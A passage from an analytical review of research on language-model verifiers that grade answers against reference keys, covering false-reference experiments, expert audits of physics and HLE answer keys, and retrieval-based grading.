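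The counts are also very small, since twelve answers are about 1% of the 1,151. When the team ran DeepSeek-V3.2 five times with identical settings, its mark changed at least once on 7% to 11% of the questions, depending on the condition. A single changed mark can create or remove a unanimous case, so the rise from 9 to 12 could easily be chance. The fall from 13 to 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

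The averages are better evidence. On the 652 answers with full human marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without the true solution and 0.084 with it. Together with the overall figures, this implies that the true solution cut the error on the other 499 answers from about 0.19 to about 0.08. Nearly all of its benefit therefore came from catching wrong and incomplete answers, while correct answers lost about 8% of their marks either way.

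In two of the published examples of over-crediting, the key reflects only one framing of the question. The first asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 answered 4,198,320 N, which is the weight of the water. The key is 2.8 × 10⁷ N, which also includes the force of the air pressing down on the pool. The second asks how much water a man must evaporate to lose 1,500 kilocalories. The key of 2.59 kg implies that each kilogram removes about 2.42 megajoules, which is right for water at body temperature. GPT-3.5's answer of 2.76 kg implies about 2.27 megajoules per kilogram, close to the usual textbook value for boiling water.

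In both cases the key's physics is better. But the human markers could see which assumption to make from the key, which the blind models didn't have. Some of what the study counts as over-crediting therefore comes from making a different assumption rather than failing to spot bad arithmetic. No people marked against the false solutions, so we can't tell from this study how often they would have followed them too.

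### Limits of the physics experiment

The prompt told the models to compare the answer with the reference solution and to be strict about what earned credit, but also to credit an alternative method if it was "clearly correct". A model that gave zero to a correct answer for disagreeing with the false solution was therefore partly following instructions. The prompt is realistic in this respect, and even mild, since SCI-Verifier and CompassVerifier forbid their verifiers to question the reference at all.

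GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 answers. (GPT-4 wrote some of the answers to a separate set of 771 Durham exam questions, which the models marked only blind.) The team treats its results as an upper limit on how well the models would mark real students, who may make different kinds of mistakes. A current policy model's wrong answers are probably harder to spot than GPT-3.5's.

The models also gave their marks without writing any reasoning, so the team tested whether reasoning changed the results for DeepSeek. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step reduced its error in every condition, from 0.185 to 0.108 with no solution, from 0.112 to 0.066 with the true solution, and from 0.369 to 0.253 with the false one. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length by default, did about as well with no solution, at 0.103. However, its error was 0.125 with the true solution and 0.391 with the false one, the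 highest in the experiment. The team suspects that it used its longer reasoning to elaborate the comparison with the solution instead of checking the physics. Written reasoning can reduce the harm from a false solution, but not reliably, and even when DeepSeek-V3.2 worked step by step, its error with the false solution was more than twice its error with none.

### Essays without an agreed answer

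Questions with numerical answers provide little evidence about contested framings. The nearest case in the Durham study is a set of short essays on subjects such as the interpretations of quantum mechanics and the disagreement between the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn about how science works. Five people who knew the course marked 55 scripts of five essays each, and so did the five models.

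If models favored consensus framings, they might rank the essays differently from the human markers, and they did. The rank correlation between the committee and the average human mark was 0.09 blind, −0.04 with the course's marking guidance, and 0.03 with the guidance and some marked example essays. None of these is distinguishable from zero. However, the human markers' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.05 on average, so there was hardly any shared human ranking for the models to differ from.

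The example essays brought the models' marks closer to the human average. The committee's typical error fell from 13 marks out of 100 to 3, while two human markers typically differed by 7. But the examples had human marks between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20, so a model could get this close by giving every essay about 13 out of 20. The rank correlation did not change, which suggests that the models did something similar.

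When the team had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the essays repeatedly, its rankings from different runs correlated with one another at more than 0.8, but never with the human ranking at more than 0.26. The model's rankings evidently reflect a stable preference that the human markers don't share. The preference might be for textbook accounts of quantum mechanics or for tidy paragraphs. Authorship may also play a part, because the models gave the AI-written essays lower marks and people did not. The team did not test what the preference was for, so this deserves a follow-up.

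### Swapping in a false answer

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite of the Durham result. Its verifiers often ignored a false reference and relied on their parametric knowledge.

The team took questions from four existing collections, including 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science questions with short factual answers. It made false references in two ways. A random swap replaced the true answer with another answer from the same collection, of the same type where possible, such as one person's name for another's. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For example, one question asks what series of features makes up Iceland, and the reference changes from volcanoes to glaciers.

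GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the true answer and another giving the false one. Each question had two references and two answers, which made four pairings, and 13 verifiers judged all of them. Lee and colleagues scored a verdict as right if it followed the supplied reference, even when that reference was false.

GPT-4o graded 98.5% of the SciQ pairings correctly with the true references and 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, and GPT-4o still graded 77.1% of those pairings correctly. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed under either kind of swap. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

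Three further results suggest that the verifiers' own beliefs caused the drop. The drop nearly vanished when the false reference was the verifier's own wrong answer, which shows that the verifier could follow a false reference it believed. When the team swapped in a person's name, the drop was larger for famous people than for obscure ones. It was also larger for questions about facts that never change than for questions about facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs. Most verifiers did worst on SciQ, and the team thinks this is because school science consists of stable facts that models know well.

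### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The average accuracy doesn't show most of the explanation. The table shows how often five of the verifiers accepted each answer on SciQ when the reference was false. These figures are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming the verifiers rarely used a third verdict that the prompt allowed, "not attempted".

| Verifier | Plausible false reference: accepts the true answer | Plausible false reference: accepts the matching false answer | Random false reference: accepts the true answer | Random false reference: accepts the matching false answer |
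|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 99.8% | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 5.8% | 97.2% | 25.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 60.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.5% | 94.1% | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.2% | 97.3% | 76.9% | 47.1% |

The most revealing part of the Durham experiment tested a correct answer against a believable false key, as in the first column of figures. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both rejected the true answer more than 90% of the time in that situation. The two studies therefore found the same behavior but scored it in opposite ways. Yeadon and colleagues count the rejection as a failure because the answer was right, while Lee and colleagues count it as a success because the verifier's job was to follow the reference.

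GPT-4o scored badly in the second study because it also rejected many false answers that agreed with a false reference, a case the first study hardly tested. When the reference was randomly swapped, GPT-4o accepted almost nothing, as if an answer had to be both true and in agreement with the reference. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, often accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference, which is the behavior that best fits the description "ignoring the reference".

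The false references were also different in kind. A random swap can be absurd, as in one published example where the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book* and the swapped reference is Bing Russell. A model can detect that error without any working, but it usually has to do the calculation to detect that a physics key is ten times too large. The Durham models had to give a mark without writing out a calculation.

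The second study used well-known facts, partly by design. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible swap only if all 13 verifiers had identified it as wrong when asked directly, so these references conflicted with what every verifier had learned. The Durham team applied no such filter, and a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a textbook exercise as firmly as a well-known fact such as what Iceland is made of.

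Training may also affect how closely a model follows the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was right on 85.2% of the SciQ pairings with randomly swapped references, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. DeepSeek-Reasoner followed the false physics solutions at least as closely as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Both results suggest that models trained to reason at length follow the reference more closely, although one study presents this as an improvement and the other as a fault.

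Telling an ordinary model to reason first had less consistent effects. It made DeepSeek-V3.2 follow the false physics solutions less and GPT-4o follow randomly swapped references less. GPT-4o's accuracy gap on SciQ between true and false references grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the responses in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one under random swaps. In all 50, GPT-4o had explicitly overruled the reference with its own knowledge.

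These differences between verifiers would matter a great deal in training. If the reference answer is false, a verifier like GPT-5 rewards the false answer and penalizes the true one. A verifier that behaves as GPT-4o did with randomly swapped references rejects nearly everything, so the whole group of sampled answers often scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Qwen2.5-72B would reward both the true and the false answer. Expert audits can measure how often real reference answers are wrong.

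### How each pull can favor consensus

The reference and the model's own knowledge can both pull a verdict toward the consensus view, but in different circumstances.

A verifier that follows the reference answer favors the consensus when that answer records the consensus. In the charcoal example, the reference answer is 11,460 years, so the verifier rejects the specialist's 11,136, which is based on the older half-life. This can happen even if the verifier has no bias of its own toward the consensus.

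Parametric knowledge biases a verifier toward the consensus answer when the reference gives a different one. If a specialist wrote the charcoal question and entered 11,136 as the reference, a verifier trained on the usual half-life might reject a candidate that matches the reference exactly. GPT-4o likewise rejected false answers that agreed with false references, but in this case the unfamiliar answer would be defensible.

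When the reference answer agrees with what the model learned in training, both influence the grade in the same direction. This is probably the usual case, because many reference answers come from the same textbooks and educational websites that language models train on.

The results on fame and on changing facts suggest that parametric knowledge would do the most harm where science has recently overturned a long-standing claim. A model learns facts that change every few months only weakly, but it will have been trained many times on a claim that stood in textbooks for decades before it is trained on the correction. For example, textbooks gave the number of planets as nine until astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. A verifier trained only on text from before that year would have firmly learned that there are nine planets, and would have to grade against a reference answer of eight.

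This is an extrapolation, and GPT-5's results count against applying it to the strongest models. GPT-5 accepted nearly every answer that matched the reference, even when the reference was false and contradicted the model's own knowledge. With a verifier like that, grades depend less on the model's own agreement with the consensus and more on who writes the reference answers.

A developer can also remove the conflict by using the verifier's own answer as the reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers from three generally weaker ones, first with no reference and then with the verifier's own answer as the reference. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, arithmetic problems and writing. For each verifier, the team measured how strongly judging an answer correctly correlated with answering the question correctly, using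 a partial correlation to account for verifiers judging right answers more accurately than wrong ones. With no reference, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons. With the verifier's own answer as the reference, it rose by about 0.35 on average and was above 0.5 in 22 comparisons.

Lin and colleagues recommend the method when no better reference is available, because it helps models that answer well to grade well. On the multiple-choice questions, it improved the verdicts of models that could answer more than half the questions themselves. The team warns, however, that a verifier that gets a question wrong may penalize a correct answer for disagreeing with its own. Some training runs in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* similarly took both the answer key and the verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B. In such a system, the verifier grades responses against the answer the model gives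 most often.

### Answers that resemble the reference

Falsifying the reference tests how a verifier grades when the reference and the answer reach different conclusions. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the Li team that built VerifyBench) instead kept the references correct and varied how closely the answers resembled them. The paper defines two biases relevant to criticisms of verifiers. Format bias means favoring an answer because it looks like the reference, and solution fixation bias means penalizing valid solutions that take a different approach from the reference's.

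The broader of their two experiments used 1,056 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from 12 kinds of task, including code and open questions. Six models scored both answers in each pair. On the original pairs, showing the models a reference answer raised their accuracy in picking the better one by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The team then had GPT-4o-mini revise each worse answer to resemble the reference, for example by borrowing a few of its terms and the way it introduced a list, without changing the facts. On the revised pairs, showing the reference lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

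The reference therefore stopped helping and did some harm, though only DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 2 points. The revision itself had a larger effect. Even without a reference, the models were 6 to 11 points less accurate on the revised pairs than on the originals, so the revised answers must have looked better in their own right. This experiment comes closer than the others in this group to testing the charge about conventional phrasing. The results support the view that the models mildly prefer the reference's wording, but most of the tasks were not science.

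In the second experiment, models had to locate the error in faulty solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, with the official solution as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each faulty solution either in the reference's style or with the reference's theorems and proof structure, and was told to leave every error in place. The team then measured how often a model that had found the error in the original missed it in the rewrite.

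Rewriting solutions in the reference's style made the models miss between 27% and 55% of the errors they had found before. When the solutions were rewritten to use the reference's method, QwQ-32B missed 47% and DeepSeek-R1 missed 36%. The comparable figures on the original solutions were 11% and 8%, so the effect is large. But it depends on the rewriting having preserved the errors. If DeepSeek-R1 repaired or moved an error while switching a solution to the reference's method, a model that noticed the change would count as having missed the error.

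Even if every rewrite was sound, the experiment doesn't test solution fixation as defined. It shows that models overlook errors in a solution that resembles the reference, which is a kind of false accept. The criticism of verifiers is that they reject correct solutions that don't resemble the reference. To test this, Li and colleagues would have needed valid solutions that used different methods, but the mathematics experiment used only faulty ones. Studies of proof grading come closer to testing this.

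### Whether permission to accept alternatives helps

None of these experiments shows whether telling the verifier that other correct approaches are acceptable reduces wrongful rejections. The Durham team included this permission in the prompt whenever it supplied a solution, so there is no comparison without it. The models still unanimously rejected 12 correct answers, but they might have rejected more without the permission. The wording also covered only alternative methods, so it gave no clear guidance on correct answers whose final value differed from the key's.

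Lee and colleagues tested the opposite instruction, telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference and ignore its own knowledge. On SciQ, the accuracy gap between true and false references fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Adding worked examples with swapped references did not reduce either gap. If a direct order to follow the reference has so little effect on plausible swaps, permission to depart from it may also have little effect, although nobody has shown this.

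Allowing a verifier to overrule a wrong reference also allows it to overrule a correct one and accept a common mistake.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to test reference-matching verifiers directly on novel, disputed or recently overturned science. The Durham questions have settled answers, and the false references in the swapping study contradict undisputed facts. The essays do cover disputed subjects, but the human markers disagreed too much to provide a standard. The claim that verifiers favor consensus framings is therefore inferred from what is known about the two pulls, and no one has measured the bias itself.

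The four-pairing design that Lee and colleagues used would suit such a test. Experimenters would choose questions on which specialists defend both a majority and a minority position, and write a reference and an answer for each position. An unbiased verifier should accept a minority answer graded against a minority reference as often as a majority answer graded against a majority reference. If it accepted the minority pair less often, it would be showing a preference for consensus, separate from any tendency to follow the reference. The mismatched pairs would show whether the verifier accepts a majority answer against a minority reference more often than a minority answer against a majority reference.

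## Expert audits of answer keys and rejected answers

To find out how often real answer keys are wrong, specialists have to work through the questions and decide whether the key, the grader or the model made the mistake. Experiments with planted false references show only how verifiers react to a wrong key.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. UGPhysics (undergraduate physics), PHYBench (up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) draw on public exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of HLE, the 2,500-question benchmark introduced in *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025). CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, and CritPt has 70 research-level challenges.

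### How the reviewers sorted the errors

On four of the benchmarks, the team collected the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Physics PhD students then reviewed each failure, using the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. They chose one of three labels:

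- A model error means that the question and the reference are sound and the model's answer is wrong.
- A grader error means that the question and the reference are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- A benchmark error means that the question or the reference is defective. This covers wrong keys, ambiguous or contradictory questions, and missing assumptions that a solver needs and cannot infer.

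Reviewers labeled a case a benchmark error whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model's answer was also wrong. The count of benchmark errors can therefore include wrong answers as well as correct ones that the grader rejected because of the key.

Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, whether or not the model had failed them. They repaired defective questions where they could. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the specialists derived their own.

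### What caused the rejections

| Benchmark | Grader | Questions tried | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a language model | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Language model | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

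On the three public-source sets, 148 of the 152 rejections were not the model's fault.

The main cause of rejection depended on the grader. Where rules alone graded the answers, 88 of 130 rejections (68%) were grader errors. Where grading involved a language model, only 7 of 120 rejections (6%) were grader errors, and 104 were benchmark errors. The language models were also strong. For UGPhysics, Ansari and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original GPT-4o judge with a newer model to recognize more equivalent answers.

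A PHYBench question shows how a rule-based grader can fail on simple algebra. The question asks for the tension T in a rope that holds three identical balls together while a fourth sits on top of them, if each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered T = P/(3√6). The reference is T = √6P/18, which is the same expression with the top and bottom multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grader scored the answer 0, even though it can give partial credit for expressions close to the reference.

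The grader gave the model no credit on a PRISM-Physics question about a diver slowing down underwater, but the reviewer wrote that the model's answer and the reference were identical. The model gave a depth of about 5.76 m, and the reference gave "(5/2) ln 10 m = 5.76 m". The other parts differed only in details such as whether t was inside or outside a fraction.

The language-model grader for HLE-Physics made a subtler mistake when it rejected an answer that the reviewer counted as correct. The question asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The reference answer is a force proportional to the separation x. The model being graded gave the same expression multiplied by an exponential factor, with a minus sign to show attraction, and added that the factor can be ignored for very small x. The reviewer accepted this because the two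 answers agree at small x and the sign is a matter of convention.

This case nearly fits the criticism that verifiers reject correct but unfamiliar derivations, since the model's derivation produced a more general formula than the key's. But even the reviewer's verdict involved some interpretation. The question mentions small x only when it describes a polymer in contact with a heat source, so a solver could reasonably give the force at any extension. On that reading, the key is incomplete and the case is a benchmark error.

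### What was wrong with the keys

Some keys contained plain mistakes. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, but the key is −√2. The question's author did the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, which should have given 2 − √2.

A question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, without giving a distance, a speed or any other data. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered that there was not enough information, but the grader marked it wrong.

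A UGPhysics question about a mass on a spring with friction offers some of the best evidence so far for the charge that verifiers favor consensus framings. At one level of friction, called critical damping, the mass settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question asks whether a mass with less friction could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner. The reference answer is "no", which matches a common simplification that critical damping gives the fastest return. The model answered "yes", and the reviewer agreed. With less friction, a mass released from rest swings through the equilibrium position, while a critically damped one only creeps toward it. The reference answer would be right if the question had added "without overshooting".

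One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a well-known model of a magnet but does not give the formula for the energy. Physicists describe the spins using two common conventions, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by adding the formula.

For two benchmarks, the specialists reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers. They found benchmark errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of the 56 in CritPt. These rates may not apply to easier material, because research-level questions rely on more conventions than school exercises and fewer people can check them.

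### How much the corrections raised the scores

The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over four attempts, or five for the original CritPt score.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
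| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These gains have different causes. On the first four benchmarks, the team dropped the defective questions and used a language model to grade new responses to the rest. Even if the model being tested had scored zero on every dropped question, dropping them alone would have raised its score only from 26.5% to 30.5% on PHYBench and from 13.0% to 17.6% on PRISM-Physics. Nearly all of the improvement on these two benchmarks therefore came from replacing the rule-based grader.

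The same calculation for HLE-Physics gives 82.3%, which is higher than the corrected score of 78.7%, so dropping 86 questions can account for the whole gain. The corrected score is justified if the reviewers were right about those questions, but it isn't independent evidence that they were. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the question sets differ, and reply that the model often answered the excluded questions correctly even though the reference was wrong.

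CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison of scores before and after an audit. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same language-model grader both times, so the gain of 26 points came almost entirely from correcting the questions and keys. Both kinds of correction mattered. One question asks which of four statements about a magnetic system are true. The key listed a and c, and the model answered a and b. The reviewer stated the missing assumptions and corrected the key to a, b and c, and the model then gave that answer.

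The CritPt result is harder to interpret. Even before any repairs, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions when the team graded it against the reviewers' own answers. The official score on all 70 questions was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation rather than defective questions, and they suspect the official grader. But the official answers are hidden, so errors in them could also explain the gap, and the 14 unreviewed questions might be harder. The reviewers could use AI tools to derive their answers, although they had to verify the results themselves. Any mistakes they adopted from those tools would raise the model's score.

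Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and that its Claude Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected set. The model, questions and grader were different, so this supports the general finding but not the exact size of the gain.

### What the physics audit could miss

On the four benchmarks where the team reviewed only failures, it could not have found false accepts. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 252 of the 502 questions, and no expert checked those answers. Some may have been wrong answers that the grader accepted by mistake or that happened to match a wrong key. The audit is therefore strong evidence about why graders reject answers, but it doesn't test the claim that they accept confident wrong answers.

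The corrected scores also depend on a language model's grading, and they are too high if it accepted some wrong answers. The team examined 45 questions that the tested model still mostly failed after the corrections. On one, all four attempts found the correct factors of 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, although the question asked for the sum of the factors. A grader without a reference could easily accept such a response because so much of its physics is correct.

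The labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was wrong, so the model was not at fault under either label. On HLE-Physics, however, reviewers split between a benchmark error and a model error on 13 of the 84 questions that two people reviewed. The final count there has only 8 model errors, so the true number could be noticeably higher. The AI's preliminary reviews may also have influenced both reviewers in the same direction.

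### Checking the rest of Humanity's Last Exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) examined all 2,500 HLE questions, including those in chemistry and biology. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the reference solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts decided which questions to accept, and they accepted 668 unchanged.

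In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, models generated other repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts could not agree or lacked the necessary knowledge or sources.

More than 27% of HLE was probably sound, because the team accepted a question only with positive evidence that it was correct, and some revisions changed only the reference solution, which doesn't affect a score based on final answers. The gains in accuracy give a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose question or answer had changed. These gains are consistent only if the changed questions make up about a quarter of the total, and most of the other models'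 results imply a similar share.

The next table covers only the 1,832 questions that did not pass the first stage, so it does not give error rates for HLE as a whole.

| Subject | Question valid | Answer valid | Reference solution invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Over 92% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Biology and medicine | Over 92% | 58.6% | 66.4% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Physics | 30.0% | Under 30% | 10.9% |

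In biology and medicine, the experts called 38.2% of these answers invalid, usually because they were wrong. The physics figures are low mostly because the experts marked about two-thirds of those questions and answers as uncertain. Physicists working for Ansari and colleagues were much more willing to call an HLE physics question defective. The two teams may have set different standards, or Zhai and colleagues may have had fewer physics specialists.

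One medical question describes a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asks where in the brain the damage is. The answer in the key was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, where this nerve begins.

One chemistry problem had an error in the question itself, so correcting the key alone would not have helped. It asked solvers to identify a lipid bound to a group of three proteins from the measured masses, but the masses it gave were inconsistent and no lipid could fit. After the experts corrected them, the lipid's mass came to 1,501 daltons, which pointed to cardiolipin.

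Experts can also introduce a preference for the consensus when they correct a key. One computer science question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asked how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than always, because the hardware runs the two steps slightly differently and produces small numerical discrepancies. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to an acceptance rate of exactly 1, as the theory predicts. That is the better textbook answer, but an engineer could defend the original for a real system, and it is wrong under the revised key.

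Models helped in both stages of this work by proposing answers and repairs and flagging questions for experts to recheck. If experts sometimes deferred to a model's wrong answer, the revised keys would agree with models too often, and part of the gain in accuracy would be spurious. Experts made the final decisions, but no outside group has checked a sample of them the way Zhai and colleagues checked HLE.

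### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A correct answer key can still be too narrow if it omits other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this problem in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, using short general-knowledge questions whose keys list one or more acceptable answers. They compared people's judgments of whether each answer was factually correct with the verdicts of a language model that saw only the references.

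Of 624 answers, the model wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. An answer that matched a reference was therefore nearly always right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error. In a later sample, the team estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, and about 4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong.

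Some references were out of date. For example, the references for a question about the largest city in Ohio list Cleveland. Columbus has since overtaken it, but the reference-only judge scored the answer "Columbus" 0.

Feng and colleagues gave some judges independent, retrieved facts in addition to the references. They tested the judges on 26 answers that the dataset marked incorrect but people judged correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1, while those that also had the retrieved facts gave average scores between 0.645 and 0.780.

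The team then built a grader called FactForm. A language model writes Wikipedia searches based only on the question, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot steer the search toward supporting evidence. A second call condenses the results into a short note. FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference without consulting the note, unless the answer also says something false about the thing asked. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm judges it against the note. If the note is inconclusive, the grader usually relies on the model's own knowledge and gives a score of at most 0.75.

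On new answers, FactForm deducted an average of 0.082 from correct ones, while three judges given only references deducted 0.161 to 0.198. It gave wrong answers slightly more credit, an average of 0.073 compared with 0.027 for the strictest of those judges. FactForm's advantage came from answers that the dataset's labels had rejected. Where the labels had accepted an answer, the strictest judge was more accurate.

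### Whether these remedies could work in science

Retrieved facts should help most with science questions whose answers can be looked up. A neuroanatomy page that places the oculomotor nerve's nucleus in the midbrain would have shown that the medical question's answer key was wrong. But an encyclopedia is unlikely to list the tension in a rope around three balls, or the angles between four stars as a moving observer sees them, so the verifier would have to solve those problems itself.

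Facts can also be too loosely worded. One question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale. The reference was 8, but FactForm accepted 9 because its note described a gale as covering both. The critical damping question could go wrong in the same way, because a passage that says critical damping gives the quickest return but omits the condition about overshooting would appear to confirm the wrong key. Encyclopedias also tend to record the accepted view, so retrieval could strengthen a preference for consensus where specialists disagree.

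FactForm accepts answers that match the reference without checking the facts, which is also riskier in science. This makes sense for trivia, where references are seldom wrong. But wrong keys are common in HLE, so a wrong answer that matches one could receive full credit. Feng and colleagues tested only short general-knowledge answers in English, and their only source was Wikipedia.

Adding more references works if they differ in substance. The Ohio question's several references were all versions of the name Cleveland, including a misspelling, so they help with unusual phrasing but not with a different answer. For the CritPt question about the magnet, a useful key would give both energies and label each with its convention. The verifier would also have to check which convention the solver used, because someone who mixed the two could arrive at a listed value by mistake. Adding the missing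 formula to the question, as the reviewer did, is simpler and leaves one correct answer.

That kind of repair takes a specialist, which is practical for a benchmark of 50 questions but not for a training set of 230,000. Developers can reduce the work by sending experts only the questions that look suspicious, as ByteDance's team did. The physics audit suggests this could work, since 86 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed were defective. On PRISM-Physics, though, the grader caused most of the failures, so discarding those questions would have removed good ones.

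A model's stated confidence could also help flag ambiguous questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with defective wording, the average confidence of every model they tested rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. However, hard questions can lower confidence too. Low confidence also would not identify a clear question with a wrong key, since the model answers without access to the key.

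### What a perfect matcher would still get wrong

A verifier that recognized every answer equivalent to the key and rejected all others would accept P/(3√6) for the rope and fix nearly all of the rule-based graders' mistakes. On HLE-Physics, it would correct only the 4 grader errors among the 98 rejections and leave the 86 defective questions unfixed.

On those questions, the perfect matcher would reject 2 − √2 because the key lists −√2, and it would reject "yes" on the damping question. It would accept only one of the two energies for the magnet. On the electron question, which gives no distance or speed, it would reject an answer that pointed out the missing data and accept 33 nanoseconds.

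The electron question shows how grading can encourage confident wrong answers even if the verifier doesn't favor a confident tone. Under the answer key, a guess can earn credit, but a correct statement that the question has no answer earns none. A model trained on enough questions like this would learn to guess.

The damage a wrong key does in training also depends on how likely solvers are to match it by accident. Few solvers will arrive at −√2, so all the sampled answers will usually score 0 and the question will give GRPO no training signal. A wrong key to a yes-or-no question is more dangerous. If the key is "no" and seven of eight sampled answers correctly say yes, the one wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. Training then pushes the model toward the common misconception.

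Among the HLE questions that failed the first check, the stored solutions in mathematics and biology were invalid more often than the final answers. Grading the derivation against a stored solution would therefore not avoid errors in the reference.

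## Grading the derivation as well as the final answer

Suppose a question asks how fast a block is moving after it slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height h. The reference solution works out the forces on the block and ends with √(2gh). One candidate gets the same result in a single line from conservation of energy. Another makes two algebra mistakes that happen to cancel. A verifier that receives only the final answer will accept both.

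The criticism about unfamiliar derivations therefore applies to verifiers that read the working. Developers have a reason to want such verifiers, because when a response is accepted, GRPO reinforces any faulty reasoning in it along with the answer. Whether these verifiers are worth using depends on how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning and how many good derivations the verifiers would reject.

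### Right answers reached by shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for right answers that models had reached by shortcuts. They say a solution takes a shortcut if its answer matches the reference but, at an essential step, it replaces the skill the question was meant to test with a method experts would not accept. The reasoning must also fail to establish the answer on its own. A method does not count as a shortcut just because it differs from the reference solution.

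Typical shortcuts include stating a formula that the question asks the solver to derive, generalizing from a few cases, and recalling a likely compound and checking only that it fits some of the data. Guessed formulas made up 66% of the shortcuts in physics, and guessed answers made up 60% of those in chemistry.

The paper's main example gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because a numerical search replaced the number theory the problem was supposed to test.

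But the search does establish the answer, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes. Once six primes multiply to the given number, no other set of primes will. A verifier that applied this standard would reject a correct derivation because of its method, which is what critics accuse verifiers of doing.

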